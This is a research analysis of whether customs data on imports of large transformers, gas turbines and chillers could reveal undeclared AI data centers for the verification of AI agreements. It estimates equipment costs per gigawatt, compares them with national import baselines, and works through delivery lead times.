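# Testing Equipment Trade Signals Against Known AI Data Centers

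## What is being tested, and why

An AI data center is one or more buildings housing the computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of the largest ones, counts neighbouring buildings as one data center when they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The big ones use about as much electricity as a city. The technology news site TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's researchers put Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, at roughly 691 megawatts (MW). Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) attribute most of the growth in AI computing capacity in 2024 to the United States and China, and expect notable expansions in several other economies, particularly in Asia and the Middle East.

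Some researchers want ways to find undeclared data centers because states may one day agree to limit AI development. Inspectors could enforce a limit on computing only at facilities they know about. Customs statistics might help find the others. A large data center needs heavy electrical and cooling equipment, much of it imported, and customs authorities record those imports. An unusual rise in recorded imports of transformers, gas turbines or chillers (an equipment trade signal) might therefore reveal a facility.

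Nobody can check that idea directly on secret facilities, but an analyst can check it on known builds, meaning large AI data centers whose existence, location, size and dates are public. The check is a backtest, in which the analyst runs a detection rule on past data as they stood at the time to see whether it would have found events that are now known. The known builds here are in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and the United States.

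### What a data center needs besides chips

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage, often 100,000 volts or more, but servers run on a few hundred volts or less. A step-down transformer at the site's substation makes the first and largest cut in voltage. Switchgear, an assembly of circuit breakers and disconnectors, routes the current onward and cuts off any circuit that develops a fault. Some operators also install gas turbines, which burn natural gas to drive a generator, because the local grid cannot supply enough power or would take too long to do so. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, cool the water that carries this heat out of the building.

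Chillers are the least dependable item on that list. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes seabed capsules that release their heat directly into the water and need no chillers. A submerged data center still needs a transformer somewhere to step down its power.

The test tracks heavy equipment, although chips are the more obvious target, because chips are small, valuable and easier to smuggle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that smugglers have probably already moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into China. A large power transformer can weigh more than a hundred tonnes and travels by ship and heavy-haul trailer. Buying one is also legal almost everywhere, so the buyer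 has little reason to lie on the customs form. The drawback is that transformers have many other buyers, so a purchase alone doesn't show that someone is building an AI data center.

The signal also exists only where the equipment is imported. In the United States, imports make up around 80% of power transformers and 50% of the smaller distribution transformers, according to KrASIA's *Chinese suppliers set to gain from global AI boom despite trade tensions*. A country that makes its own equipment, as China does, could build many data centers without any trace in its import figures.

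### How a shipment becomes a statistic

When a transformer arrives at a port, the importer or a customs broker files a declaration that states what the goods are, their value, their weight or number, and the country they come from. The declaration identifies the goods by HS code, a six-digit number from the Harmonized System, which customs authorities worldwide use to classify goods. Countries can add further digits, and the United States adds four for a total of ten. The statistical office then adds up all declarations with the same code, month and partner country and publishes the totals, usually weeks or months later.

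That last step removes the importer's name, the delivery address and the purpose of the purchase, leaving only totals such as the dollar value of large transformers Malaysia imported from South Korea in March. A flag from such data can therefore identify a country and a period, but not a site. Commercial vendors such as Panjiva sell more detailed records for countries that release them, and Panjiva's *Supply Chain Edge* has described surging shipments of cooling systems, transformers and servers.

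The test uses four codes.

| HS code | Goods under the code | Other large buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 8504.23 | Liquid-filled transformers above 10,000 kVA | Grid companies, power plants, smelters, desalination plants |
| 8411.82 | Gas turbines above 5,000 kW, excluding aircraft jet and propeller engines | Power stations, pipeline compressor stations, oil and gas fields |
| 8418.69 | Refrigerating equipment without a more specific code, including water chillers | Hotels, hospitals, district cooling, food processing |
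| 8415.82 | Air-conditioning machines with a refrigerating unit and no reversible heating cycle, excluding window, wall, split and vehicle types | Offices, shops, factories |

None of these codes fits data centers exactly. The last one covers air conditioners rather than chillers in the strict sense, but the test includes it because some data centers use air conditioners to cool their halls. The test leaves out switchgear, which falls under several headings with a very wide range of buyers. The 8411.82 total also misses some turbines, because customs normally files a gas turbine under 8502.39 when the manufacturer ships it already joined to its generator.

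Trade code 8504.23 covers only transformers above 10,000 kVA. A kilovolt-ampere (kVA) measures the power a transformer can carry, and for a data center 10,000 kVA is about 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips draw roughly that much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster drawing about 6 MW. A single transformer below the 10,000 kVA floor could supply one of these clusters, but it would be recorded under a neighbouring code. Data for 8504.23 can therefore only provide evidence about large sites.

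Every international shipment is also recorded by the exporting country. If South Korea sells Malaysia a transformer, Malaysia logs an import and South Korea logs an export. Analysts use the exporter's entry, called mirror data, when the importer's figure is late, missing or doubtful. This is the main protection against a government that stops publishing its trade data. The two records rarely match exactly. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters usually don't, a shipment can leave in one month and arrive in another, and goods that pass through a trading hub may appear in the exporter's records as sales to the hub.

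National imports clearly rise with AI construction. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*, the economist Michael Waugh used a language model to sort US import codes by their relevance to AI and rated 645 highly relevant. Imports of some electric power and cooling goods on that list rose sharply. The list also includes refined copper cathodes, whose import value rose 150 percent from 2023. This is good evidence of a link, but it comes from the country building the most AI data centers, after the boom was widely known, and copper has many other uses. Power equipment is also a small part of the spending. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, an advocacy group for domestic producers, puts transformers at about $30 billion and servers, chips and related computing goods at nearly $580 billion.

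### What the verification proposals say about trade data

Papers on verifying AI agreements discuss customs data mostly as a way to track chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists "customs data analysis" as one of its ten methods. It classes the method under national technical means, the arms-control term for methods a state can use without the other side's consent. The warning sign is a sudden surge in imports of high-performance GPUs "or other critical components" into a region, far beyond what the declared facilities there need. Electrical transformers would fit that wording. The paper does not specify how large the excess must be, and it reports no test of the method on past cases.

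The precedent Wasil and colleagues cite is also a loose fit. Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme, checks individual arms sales before and after shipment. Its officials start with a named buyer and a licence, whereas an analyst of import totals has neither.

Wasil and colleagues concede two weaknesses that bear directly on this test. Countries with advanced industry can make key components at home, and telling authorised from unauthorised uses of an import "is likely to be challenging". The second weakness must be worse for transformers than for AI chips, since a shipment of AI chips at least implies an AI data center somewhere.

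Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less favourable to the idea. Their scheme relies on six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper lists information from data center suppliers only as a supplement, noting that data centers contain many specialised components besides chips, and it does not list customs statistics separately. Baker and colleagues give the supplements a lesser role because each is either very limited in scope or open to evasion even when done well. They acknowledge, however, that evading a weak check can expose a state to a stronger one. For instance, a state that hides a data center underwater has to hire one of the few firms that know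 how to build it, and someone at that firm may talk. The same could be true of a state that avoids imports by buying transformers from a domestic maker.

Scher and Thiergart go further and argue that chips are a more reliable target than data centers, though they recommend that monitors also watch data center construction. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, a 6 MW site is easy for a state to hide, and most data centers hold no AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that matter. The supply-chain tracking that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose takes the same approach, relying mainly on sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies.

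Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies of eight proposals, including the four just described, into common categories. Their tables have rows for satellite surveillance, power consumption monitoring and financial intelligence, but none for imports of power or cooling equipment. The nearest is "detect illegal chip trade", which they credit to two of the eight. Because they merge similar policies into one row, the tables could omit a passing mention of tracking these imports, but none of the eight proposals seems to have developed the idea.

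### Three versions of the question

Whether trade figures "would have revealed" a data center depends on whether the flag must come before the public announcement, before satellite images show construction, or before energization, when the site first draws power through its permanent supply. The warning time runs from the publication of the trade figure that triggers the flag to the chosen event. It doesn't start when the ship docks, because nobody outside customs could have acted on the shipment then.

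Detecting a site before it is energized should be the easiest test. A site cannot draw grid power through its permanent supply until its transformer is in place, so an imported transformer always arrives first, and the test can fail only if the signal is too faint to detect or the trade data are published too late. For an ordinary site, this is also the least useful warning, because construction will have been visible for months. It would be more useful for a facility underground or inside a disguised industrial building, both of which Teague and colleagues consider likelier evasion routes than the seabed.

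It looks hard to detect a data center from import data before it shows up in satellite images, because builders clear land long before they need transformers. Epoch AI says its researchers found an Amazon data center in Madison County, Mississippi, by starting from a large patch of freshly cleared ground. Import data would very likely have revealed a site like that later. It might still help show where to search if nobody had been looking at the right county or country.

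Whether a flag comes before the announcement depends largely on how much publicity the builder wants. A company that is courting investors may announce a campus before it has ordered anything, while one that wants quiet may say nothing until the halls are full. Announced dates are also unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that images of Khazna's Ajman site in the UAE and xAI's Colossus in Memphis do not agree with the companies' own accounts. Undeclared facilities have no announcement, so a good result on this version of the test applies to them less directly than a good result on the other two.

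### What a backtest adds

Large data centers need large transformers, which most countries import, so transformer imports should rise when a large data center is built. Even if they do, the method can still be useless for detecting data centers. The increase may be too small to distinguish from the baseline, meaning the imports expected in that country and month with no large AI data center under way. A new solar farm or desalination plant may cause the same increase. The trade data may also be published only after the data center has opened.

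A backtest measures how often these failures occur. The hit rate is the share of known builds that the rule flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of country-years without a large AI build that it flags, which an analyst can estimate by running the rule on countries that have no such build. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a flag should shift belief. For example, a hypothetical rule that flags 80% of known builds and 40% of country-years without a large one has a ratio of 2, so a flag from it would justify little more than a second look.

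A backtest also guards against hindsight. Waugh's list of 645 codes is sensible in 2026, but an analyst in 2022 did not have it. Statistical offices also revise their figures, so the test should use the data vintage (the published version) available at the time.

Testing a detection method on known sites can show how small a data center it can find. Joshua Clymer did this with a classifier that looks for data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The field got a working detection limit from this small test, which general arguments about cooling towers had not provided. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the limit rests on this single analysis.

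No comparable test seems to exist for trade data. Two targeted searches found no published backtest of equipment imports against known AI data centers, but they could have missed one, and a customs service or intelligence agency that had run such a test probably would not publish it. For now, the test has to combine published trade figures, equipment specifications and construction dates. Some of its results will be measured and others calculated, and some of the numbers it needs are not available in public data.

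## How large a trace one data center should leave

To find a data center in import figures, an analyst first needs a rough estimate of how many dollars it should add to them. The analyst starts with the power the computers draw and uses it to estimate spending on transformers, turbines and chillers. Nearly all of the estimate is calculated, because operators rarely publish what they pay for this equipment, and some of the inputs are assumptions.

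A data center should add about $60 million of transformer imports per gigawatt (GW) of computing, though anything from $20 million to $190 million is defensible. Sixty million dollars is more than Malaysia's transformer imports in a normal year, about 40% of the figure for the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and about 5% of the figure for the United States.

### From megawatts to transformers

The estimate starts from the IT load, which is the power that the servers and network equipment draw. Company announcements often give the power of the whole site instead. A site announced at 1 GW may have an IT load nearer 770 MW, so using the announced figure would overstate the trace by about 30%.

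Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add to the IT load. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT load for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for everyone else. It bases the second figure partly on an industry survey that found an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW and up. Google reported only 1.09 across its sites in 2025. With the midpoint multiplier of 1.3, a site with 1,000 MW of IT load would draw a peak of 1,300 MW at the substation. The multiplier is probably closer to 1.4 for an air-cooled site in a desert.

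Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA), where 1 MVA is 1,000 kVA. The MVA figure is slightly higher than the megawatt figure because alternating-current equipment also carries some current that does no useful work. At an assumed power factor (the ratio of useful power to total power) of 0.95, 1,300 MW needs about 1,370 MVA.

Operators also buy spare capacity so that a site keeps running when a transformer fails. If a site has three transformers where two could carry the load, the redundancy factor is 1.5, which brings the total to about 2,050 MVA. Having six where five would do gives a factor of 1.2, and a full duplicate set gives 2. These factors are also assumptions, and they affect the total much more than the power factor does.

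Finally, the power may pass through several transformers in a row. The usual arrangement has a large transformer at the substation and many small ones near the halls, which typically handle 2 or 3 MVA each. Only the first step counts under 8504.23, because the small units fall below its 10 MVA floor. A very large campus might step down twice at high capacity, and a campus with its own gas turbines needs further large transformers to raise the generators' voltage. Either would roughly double the total for the power that takes the extra step. The full calculation is:

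MVA = IT load in MW × overhead ÷ power factor × redundancy × voltage steps

For 1 GW this gives 1,000 × 1.3 ÷ 0.95 × 1.5 × 1, or about 2,050 MVA. For 200 MW it gives about 410 MVA.

### What the transformers cost

Public prices per kVA for large transformers differ by a factor of more than four. *Making the connection* (2025), a report by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, models a US-built 20 MVA unit at $1.28 million, or $64 per kVA. Wood Mackenzie's web article of the same title gives an average 2024 price of almost $3 million for a 211 MVA unit, or about $14 per kVA.

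Size explains part of the gap. The amount of steel and copper in a transformer grows roughly with the three-quarter power of its rating, so a unit ten times as large should need nearly six times the material. But the 211 MVA unit costs only 2.3 times as much as the 20 MVA one, so the two prices probably aren't for comparable purchases. The $14 figure seems best treated as a lower bound.

*Global Transformer Price Trends and Market Insights*, a web page from the transformer maker Taishan Transformer, lists $28 to $40 per kVA for 100 MVA units. A vendor's web page is a weak source, but this one covers transformers of about the right size. According to Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*, US data centers have been turning to Chinese manufacturers for units of 100 MVA and above because the wait is shorter. The calculation therefore uses $30 per kVA.

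| Step | Low | Working value | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Power factor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Redundancy | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Large voltage steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MVA for 1 GW of IT load | 1,520 | 2,050 | 2,950 |
| Price per kVA | $14 | $30 | $64 |
| Value for 1 GW | $21 million | $62 million | $189 million |
| Value for 200 MW | $4 million | $12 million | $38 million |

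The true value is more likely near the middle of the range, because the extremes require every factor to err in the same direction. The price contributes most to the spread, and a few dozen customs records of actual 100 MVA shipments would narrow the range considerably.

Epoch AI's cost model puts 1 GW of IT load at $38 billion, with $12 billion for construction and the rest for servers and networks. Transformers at $62 million would be about 0.5% of the construction cost. The $30 billion that the Coalition for a Prosperous America counts as transformers must cover far more than the goods under code 8504.23, since US imports under that code were about $1 billion in 2022.

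The last multiplier is the imported share. KrASIA and Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* both put it at 80% for US power transformers, which lowers the US trace for 1 GW to about $49 million. Data centers may import more than the average buyer, because utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers and data centers haven't. But US factories are expanding, and some of them import finished transformer cores from Mexico and Canada to avoid steel tariffs. The import figures then include the core under a different code and omit the transformer. For the other three countries, the calculation assumes that imports supply everything, which overstates the trace wherever a local factory gets the order.

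### Turbines leave a bigger trace, when there are any

If the grid supplies the site, the expected turbine import is zero. If the site generates its own power, the expected import value is its on-site generating capacity times the price per kilowatt.

Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* forecasts a gas turbine price of $600 per kW by the end of 2027. The 195% increase implies a 2019 price of about $200 per kW. The cost of whole power plants provides a rough cross-check. *The New Reality of Power Generation* (2025), by GridLab, a non-profit that advises on grid policy, finds that recent US combined-cycle plants, which add a steam turbine to recover waste heat, routinely cost $2,000 per kW or more. Wood Mackenzie puts the gas turbine at 20 to 30% of the cost of such a project, which gives $400 to $600 per kW of plant capacity. The price per kW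 of the gas turbine alone would be somewhat higher, because the steam turbine supplies part of the plant's output.

At $400 to $600 per kW, a 1 GW data center that generates all 1,300 MW on site needs $520 million to $780 million of turbines, before any spares. A 200 MW one needs $104 million to $156 million. The turbine bill is therefore roughly 8 to 13 times the transformer bill. The Gulf states and Malaysia would import most of these turbines, since the three main makers of large turbines are American, German and Japanese. The imported share is harder to guess in the United States because one of the three, GE Vernova, is American.

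A turbine order can also reach customs as one large entry in a single month. One 300 MW turbine at $600 per kW costs $180 million, more than the UAE spent on all its imports of large transformers in 2023. The 1 GW site's transformers are about 20 units of 100 MVA at some $3 million each. Developers open large campuses in stages, and Epoch AI estimates that each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, draws about 147 MW. With the same redundancy, one such building needs about 230 MVA of transformers, or $7 million. A whole campus can therefore appear in the statistics as a series of $7 million additions over many months, though the timing of deliveries needs separate treatment.

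An ordinary power station leaves the same trace in trade data as a data center's private one, so a spike in turbine imports could come from either. Turbine orders have also jumped overall. S&P Global reports that manufacturers booked 51 GW of heavy-duty turbine orders for the United States in 2025, compared with an average of less than 10 GW a year over the past two decades. US turbine imports would therefore surge whether or not any particular data center existed.

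Smaller turbines would make the trace smoother and harder to see. According to Utility Dive, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, found that 70% of the gas turbines ordered in a recent year were under 100 MW and 26% were under 20 MW. A 20 MW unit at $600 per kW costs $12 million. Makers often ship units of that size attached to a generator, which normally keeps them out of the 8411.82 total.

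### Chillers

The chiller calculation divides the heat load by 3.517 kW, or one ton of refrigeration, and multiplies the result by a price per ton. For 1 GW of IT load alone, the heat load is about 284,000 tons.

Trane's *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1 GW AI Factory*, a reference design from a large maker of cooling equipment, gives a more realistic figure. It divides the site into blocks of 512 server racks that each produce 102.4 MW of heat. In each block, ten chillers of about 2,900 tons each cool the liquid that runs to the chips, and a second loop adds about 3,900 tons for the air-cooled parts. That makes about 33,000 tons of cooling per block, or about 320,000 tons for 1 GW and 65,000 tons for 200 MW.

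No dated public price per ton turned up for chillers of this size, so the estimate here uses an assumed price of $300 to $600 per ton. At that price, 1 GW would need roughly $100 million to $190 million of chillers, which is more than the working value for transformers. Each additional $100 per ton adds about $32 million to the estimate.

Chillers are a poor trade signal to search for. Trane's design cools with outside air whenever the weather is cool enough, and some sites reject their heat through cooling towers and may need few or no chillers. The equipment also arrives as well over 100 separate machines, each worth one or two million dollars at the assumed price, which makes them hard to distinguish from other buyers' orders.

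### What each country normally imports

A $62 million trace can only be judged against the imports that would have arrived anyway. Three anonymous statistical pages, titled *United Arab Emirates*, *Saudi Arabia* and *Malaysia*, give annual imports under 8504.23 up to 2019. TrendEconomy's *Annual International Trade Statistics by Country (HS)* (2024) adds the UAE for 2023, and the trade-data site OEC adds Saudi Arabia and the United States for 2022. The figures are in millions of dollars, and the US value for 2018 is calculated from the growth rate given for 2019.

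| Country | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 156 | 173 | 161 | 110 | 123 | 158 (2023) |
| Saudi Arabia | – | – | 290 | 95 | 168 | 152 (2022) |
| Malaysia | 70 | 54 | 49 | 48 | 50 | 50 (2019) |
| United States | – | – | – | 872 | 891 | 1,020 (2022) |

These are old numbers for a test about the 2020s. For Malaysia the newer figures cover only the wider heading 8504, where OEC shows imports in October 2024 up just 1.34% on a year earlier. That heading is a bad substitute. In the UAE in 2023, large transformers made up only 12% of it, and 70% was static converters, a class that includes power supplies for all kinds of electronics. A data center's substation would disappear inside such a total. (Its power supplies might not, but so many other goods contain them that they would make a worse signal still.)

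The UAE figure also includes goods that didn't stay there. TrendEconomy records $53 million of exports under 8504.23 from the UAE in 2023, a third of the value of its imports. Some of that may be local production, but much is probably re-export. Saudi Arabia seems to be a major destination, since the UAE supplied $164 million of the $882 million that Saudi Arabia imported under the wider heading in 2022, according to OEC. A transformer for a Saudi data center could therefore appear first in the UAE's imports, so an analyst studying the UAE should subtract its exports or check where the goods went.

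### The smallest build that would stand out

Whether a trace stands out depends on how much imports normally vary from year to year. A rough yardstick is twice the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how far a typical year's imports are from the average. If yearly imports followed a bell curve, they would exceed the average by twice that distance in only about one year in 40 by chance. This yardstick only gives an idea of scale, and the proper threshold should be chosen as part of the detection rule.

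The UAE's imports from 2015 to 2019 averaged $145 million with a standard deviation of $27 million, so a trace would need to reach two standard deviations, or about $54 million. At $62 million per GW, this corresponds to about 870 MW of IT load. The other rows use the same calculation. The US row uses four scattered years (2014, 2018, 2019 and 2022), with the 2014 value worked back from a published growth rate, and the Saudi row uses only three years.

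| Country | 1 GW as share of newest year | 200 MW as share of newest year | Trace needed to stand out | Smallest build at $30 per kVA | Range over low and high inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 39% | 8% | $54 million | 870 MW | 0.3–2.5 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 41% | 8% | $197 million | 3.2 GW | 1–9 GW |
| Malaysia | 124% | 25% | $18 million | 290 MW | 0.1–0.8 GW |
| United States | 5% | 1% | $159 million | 3.2 GW | 1–9 GW |

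Saudi Arabia and the UAE have almost the same baseline, but Saudi imports are far more erratic. They fell by two-thirds in 2018 and then rose by 78% in 2019. The published growth rate since 2014 implies that Saudi imports were above $400 million in 2014. Because they can change by $200 million without any AI data center, only the largest AI data centers will stand out in the Saudi data.

The method has the best chance of working in Malaysia, although the country's baseline is less steady than the table suggests. The growth rate on the Malaysian page implies imports of only about $33 million in 2014, so they more than doubled in 2015. Applying the rule that year would have falsely indicated a new data center. Including 2014 in the baseline raises the smallest detectable build from 290 MW to about 380 MW.

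A 200 MW data center would not stand out in any of the four countries at the working value. With the high inputs, it would stand out only in Malaysia.

All of these thresholds are probably too low. They assume that every transformer arrives in the same calendar year, so if deliveries are split evenly between two years, the smallest visible build doubles. They also compare recent prices with variation from a period when transformers were cheaper. The 211 MVA unit that cost almost $3 million in 2024 cost $1.9 million in 2019. If the variation grew with prices, the smallest visible build would be more than 50% larger, or roughly 1.4 GW in the UAE and 450 MW in Malaysia.

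The US threshold has almost certainly moved further than that. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the US market for power transformers above 10 MVA has grown by nearly 300% since 2020. If imports kept pace and still varied by the same percentage, a single data center would now have to exceed 10 GW to stand out in the national total. Data centers caused some of this growth, but much of it came from elsewhere. Demand grew fastest for the transformers that connect generators to the grid, which also fall under 8504.23. It rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, which Wood Mackenzie attributes to new renewable power plants.

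### Price inflation can look like a data center

Import statistics record value, which rises with prices. *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally*, an article in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, cites customs figures showing that China's transformer exports grew by nearly 36% in 2025, to 64.6 billion yuan. The average price per unit rose by about a third, to 205,000 yuan, so the number of transformers exported grew by only about 2%.

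A price rise of a third would add about $53 million to the UAE's 2023 imports even if the country bought the same transformers. An 855 MW data center would add the same amount, and that is almost exactly the smallest site the yardstick could detect. In Malaysia, the same price rise would look like a site of about 270 MW, and in the United States, starting from the 2022 figure, like one of nearly 7 GW.

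A one-third rise probably overstates inflation for large units. The Chinese average covers transformers of every size, and at 205,000 yuan (about $29,000) it mostly reflects small ones. It would also rise if buyers switched to larger units, even if no unit's price changed. Wood Mackenzie's index for US power transformers, which should be closer to a like-for-like comparison, rose only 15% from January 2023 to 2025. Even a 15% rise would add about $24 million to the UAE's imports, as much as a 385 MW site would.

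Using declared weight avoids much of this problem, because a transformer of a given rating needs much the same steel and copper whatever its price. If a 100 MVA unit weighs about 100 tonnes, a 1 GW site would add some 2,000 tonnes. Weight data have their own errors, and they don't help to distinguish a data center from a solar farm. But if value rises while tonnage stays flat, an analyst can discard the flag. Dividing values by a price index works less well, because the index may cover the wrong country or size of transformer.

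### The best signal for its noise

Turbines produce the largest trace by far, and a data center's order would stand out in a country that rarely buys them. But a site on the grid leaves no turbine trace, and a gas-fired power station's order looks the same as a data center's. Turbines are therefore a poor main signal in the Gulf states, which rely heavily on gas for electricity. The comparison also remains provisional without a table of each country's normal imports under 8411.82, like the one for transformers.

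Transformers look like the best single choice, mainly because almost all large sites need them, whether they use grid power or their own turbines. Their trace is small, but for a 1 GW site it would be about 3.5 times the yardstick in Malaysia, just above it in the UAE, and about a third of it in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Chillers rank last because their price is uncertain, some designs need few of them, and many other buyers import under the same trade code.

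A combination might work better than any one of the three. A new gas-fired power station needs turbines and transformers but not a data center's 30,000 tons of cooling per 100 MW, and a new hotel district needs chillers but few large transformers. A rise in tonnage under both 8504.23 (transformers) and 8418.69 (chillers) within about a year would therefore be stronger evidence of a data center than a rise in either alone. A desalination plant or a fast-growing city could still produce both, and how often that happens has to be estimated from the historical data.

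## When the equipment arrives and when the build becomes public

Whether a customs figure gives any warning depends on the timing of two sequences of events. A buyer orders a transformer, the factory delivers it months or years later, a ship carries it, customs records its entry, and the statistical office publishes the total. Meanwhile, the developer negotiates for land and power, announces the site, breaks ground, puts up buildings that satellites can see, energizes the site, and expands it to full capacity.

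### A worked example

Suppose a data center has one substation and is in a country that imports its transformers. The developer orders the transformers in January 2025 and waits 128 weeks, the average Wood Mackenzie found for US power transformers in the second quarter of 2025. The shell takes 19 months to build, within the 18 to 24 months that Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* gives for most US markets. Fitting out the halls takes another five months, in line with the 150 days that Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* assumes between a finished roof and first operation.

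The example also assumes two months for shipping, two months between customs entry and publication, and five months for haulage, installation and testing between customs entry and energization. These three values are guesses and will differ by country.

| Date | Equipment | Project |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Developer orders transformers | Negotiations over land and power |
| October 2025 | Factory queue | Announcement |
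| January 2026 | Factory queue | Ground-breaking |
| February 2026 | Factory queue | Cleared land visible from space |
| June 2027 | Transformers leave the factory | Shell nearly finished |
| August 2027 | Customs entry | Roof finished |
| October 2027 | Publication of the August figure | Fitting out |
| January 2028 | Transformers in use | Energization |
| January 2029 | – | Full capacity |

Subtracting the publication date from the date of each event gives the warning times, and a negative number means that the flag came too late:

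- Announcement: October 2025 minus October 2027 = −24 months
- Visible construction: February 2026 minus October 2027 = −20 months
- Energization: January 2028 minus October 2027 = +3 months

The factory's delivery time does not change how much warning there is before energization. If the site is waiting for its transformers and the factory is six months late, the customs entry, the publication and the energization all move by six months. The three-month warning is the five months between port and energization minus the two months the statistical office takes to publish. If the office took six months, it would publish after the site had power. The warning would be longer at a site whose transformers arrive on time and then wait for a grid connection.

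Annual data or staged construction could also easily eliminate the three-month warning. The thresholds in the previous section used calendar-year totals, and the 2027 total would appear around February 2028, a month after energization. With staged construction, one 147 MW building adds about $7 million to Malaysia's imports, but a trace needs to reach about $18 million to stand out, so the analyst would have to wait for the third building's transformers. If each set arrives three months after the one before, the flag comes six months later. That is three months after the first energization, but still nine months before full capacity.

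### Delivery times

Estimates of the wait for a large transformer range from one year to five. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) puts the wait above 12 months for most power transformers and above 24 months for the largest. People's Daily gives 18 months to two years for European and American makers and claims that Chinese makers are often far quicker. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) estimate up to four years for high-capacity units, and the Coalition for a Prosperous America estimates up to five.

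Much of this disagreement comes from comparing averages with worst cases. webhosting.today's *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026* (2026) attributes the five-year wait to one major US manufacturer "in extreme cases", and gives the same 128-week average as Wood Mackenzie. The buyer's location probably matters too, since Wood Mackenzie's average is for the US market and a developer in Malaysia or the Gulf can more easily buy from China. It is unclear how much time that saves, because People's Daily also reports that many Chinese makers have full order books, with some data center orders scheduled through 2027.

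A backtest on data centers that opened by 2025 needs transformer lead times from earlier years. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that the average wait rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. According to the Coalition, however, large transformers already took 24 to 30 months (104 to 130 weeks) before 2020. The two series probably cover different sizes of transformer. An analyst who applied the Coalition's figure to transformers ordered in 2021 for a 200 MW site could date the order more than a year too early.

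Gas turbines take longer, and the wait has grown quickly. In April 2025 GE Vernova said new orders would arrive in 2028, according to Energy Connects' *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers* (2025). By July 2026 GE Vernova (2026) expected to finish the year mostly sold out through 2030 and had signed agreements for 2031, so a new customer would wait four years or more. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports delivery times of five years. Siemens Energy may be somewhat faster. S&P Global reported in June 2026 that Siemens Energy was booked out until fiscal 2028, with slots for 2029 and 2030 filling quickly.

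Quoted waits vary partly because they start from different points. Buyers often reserve a production slot before they place a firm order, and Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations within six to 12 months on average. Counting from the firm order makes the wait look shorter by that amount. In S&P Global's coverage from May 2025, one interviewee said most makers were quoting five years or more, while one manufacturer estimated one to two years. The starting point can't explain that whole gap, and turbine size probably accounts for some of the rest.

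Chillers have much shorter lead times. *Supply chain* (2026), from the construction consultancy Linesight, gives roughly 20 to 43 weeks worldwide for chillers and other cooling plant, and 26 to 40 weeks in the United States and Canada.

### The order can precede ground-breaking

The table below shows when the developer must order equipment for the same hypothetical site, which breaks ground in January 2026 and whose equipment must leave the factory in June 2027.

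| Equipment | Delivery time | Latest order date | Relative to ground-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 months | June 2026 | 5 months after |
| Transformer | 18 months | December 2025 | 1 month before |
| Transformer | 128 weeks | January 2025 | 12 months before |
| Transformer | 5 years | June 2022 | 43 months before |
| Gas turbine | 3 years | June 2024 | 19 months before |
| Gas turbine | 5 years | June 2022 | 43 months before |
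| Chiller | 20 weeks | January 2027 | 12 months after |
| Chiller | 43 weeks | August 2026 | 7 months after |

Manufacturers' order books could therefore show a build much earlier than customs records do. With a 128-week wait, the developer orders nine months before the announcement and 33 months before the trade figure. This advantage is fairly new. With the 50-week wait that Wood Mackenzie gives for 2021, the same developer could have ordered five months after breaking ground, when satellite images would already have shown the site.

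webhosting.today takes the argument further and concludes that every campus announced in 2025 depends on transformer orders that developers needed to place in 2023 or 2024 at the latest. That is too strong. It follows only if the developer buys new transformers at the average US wait or longer and wants to open within 12 to 18 months, and a developer can avoid either condition by buying from a faster supplier or by opening later.

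The record of delays might show how many developers ordered early. The Coalition reports that almost half of the US data centers planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation, largely because of equipment shortages, which would suggest that many developers ordered too late. SemiAnalysis' *Stop saying half of 2026 US datacenter* (2026) rejects the claim. The firm, which runs its own tracker of data center construction, traces the claim to an April 2026 Bloomberg article that other outlets exaggerated. If SemiAnalysis is right, most developers either ordered well ahead or found faster sources of equipment.

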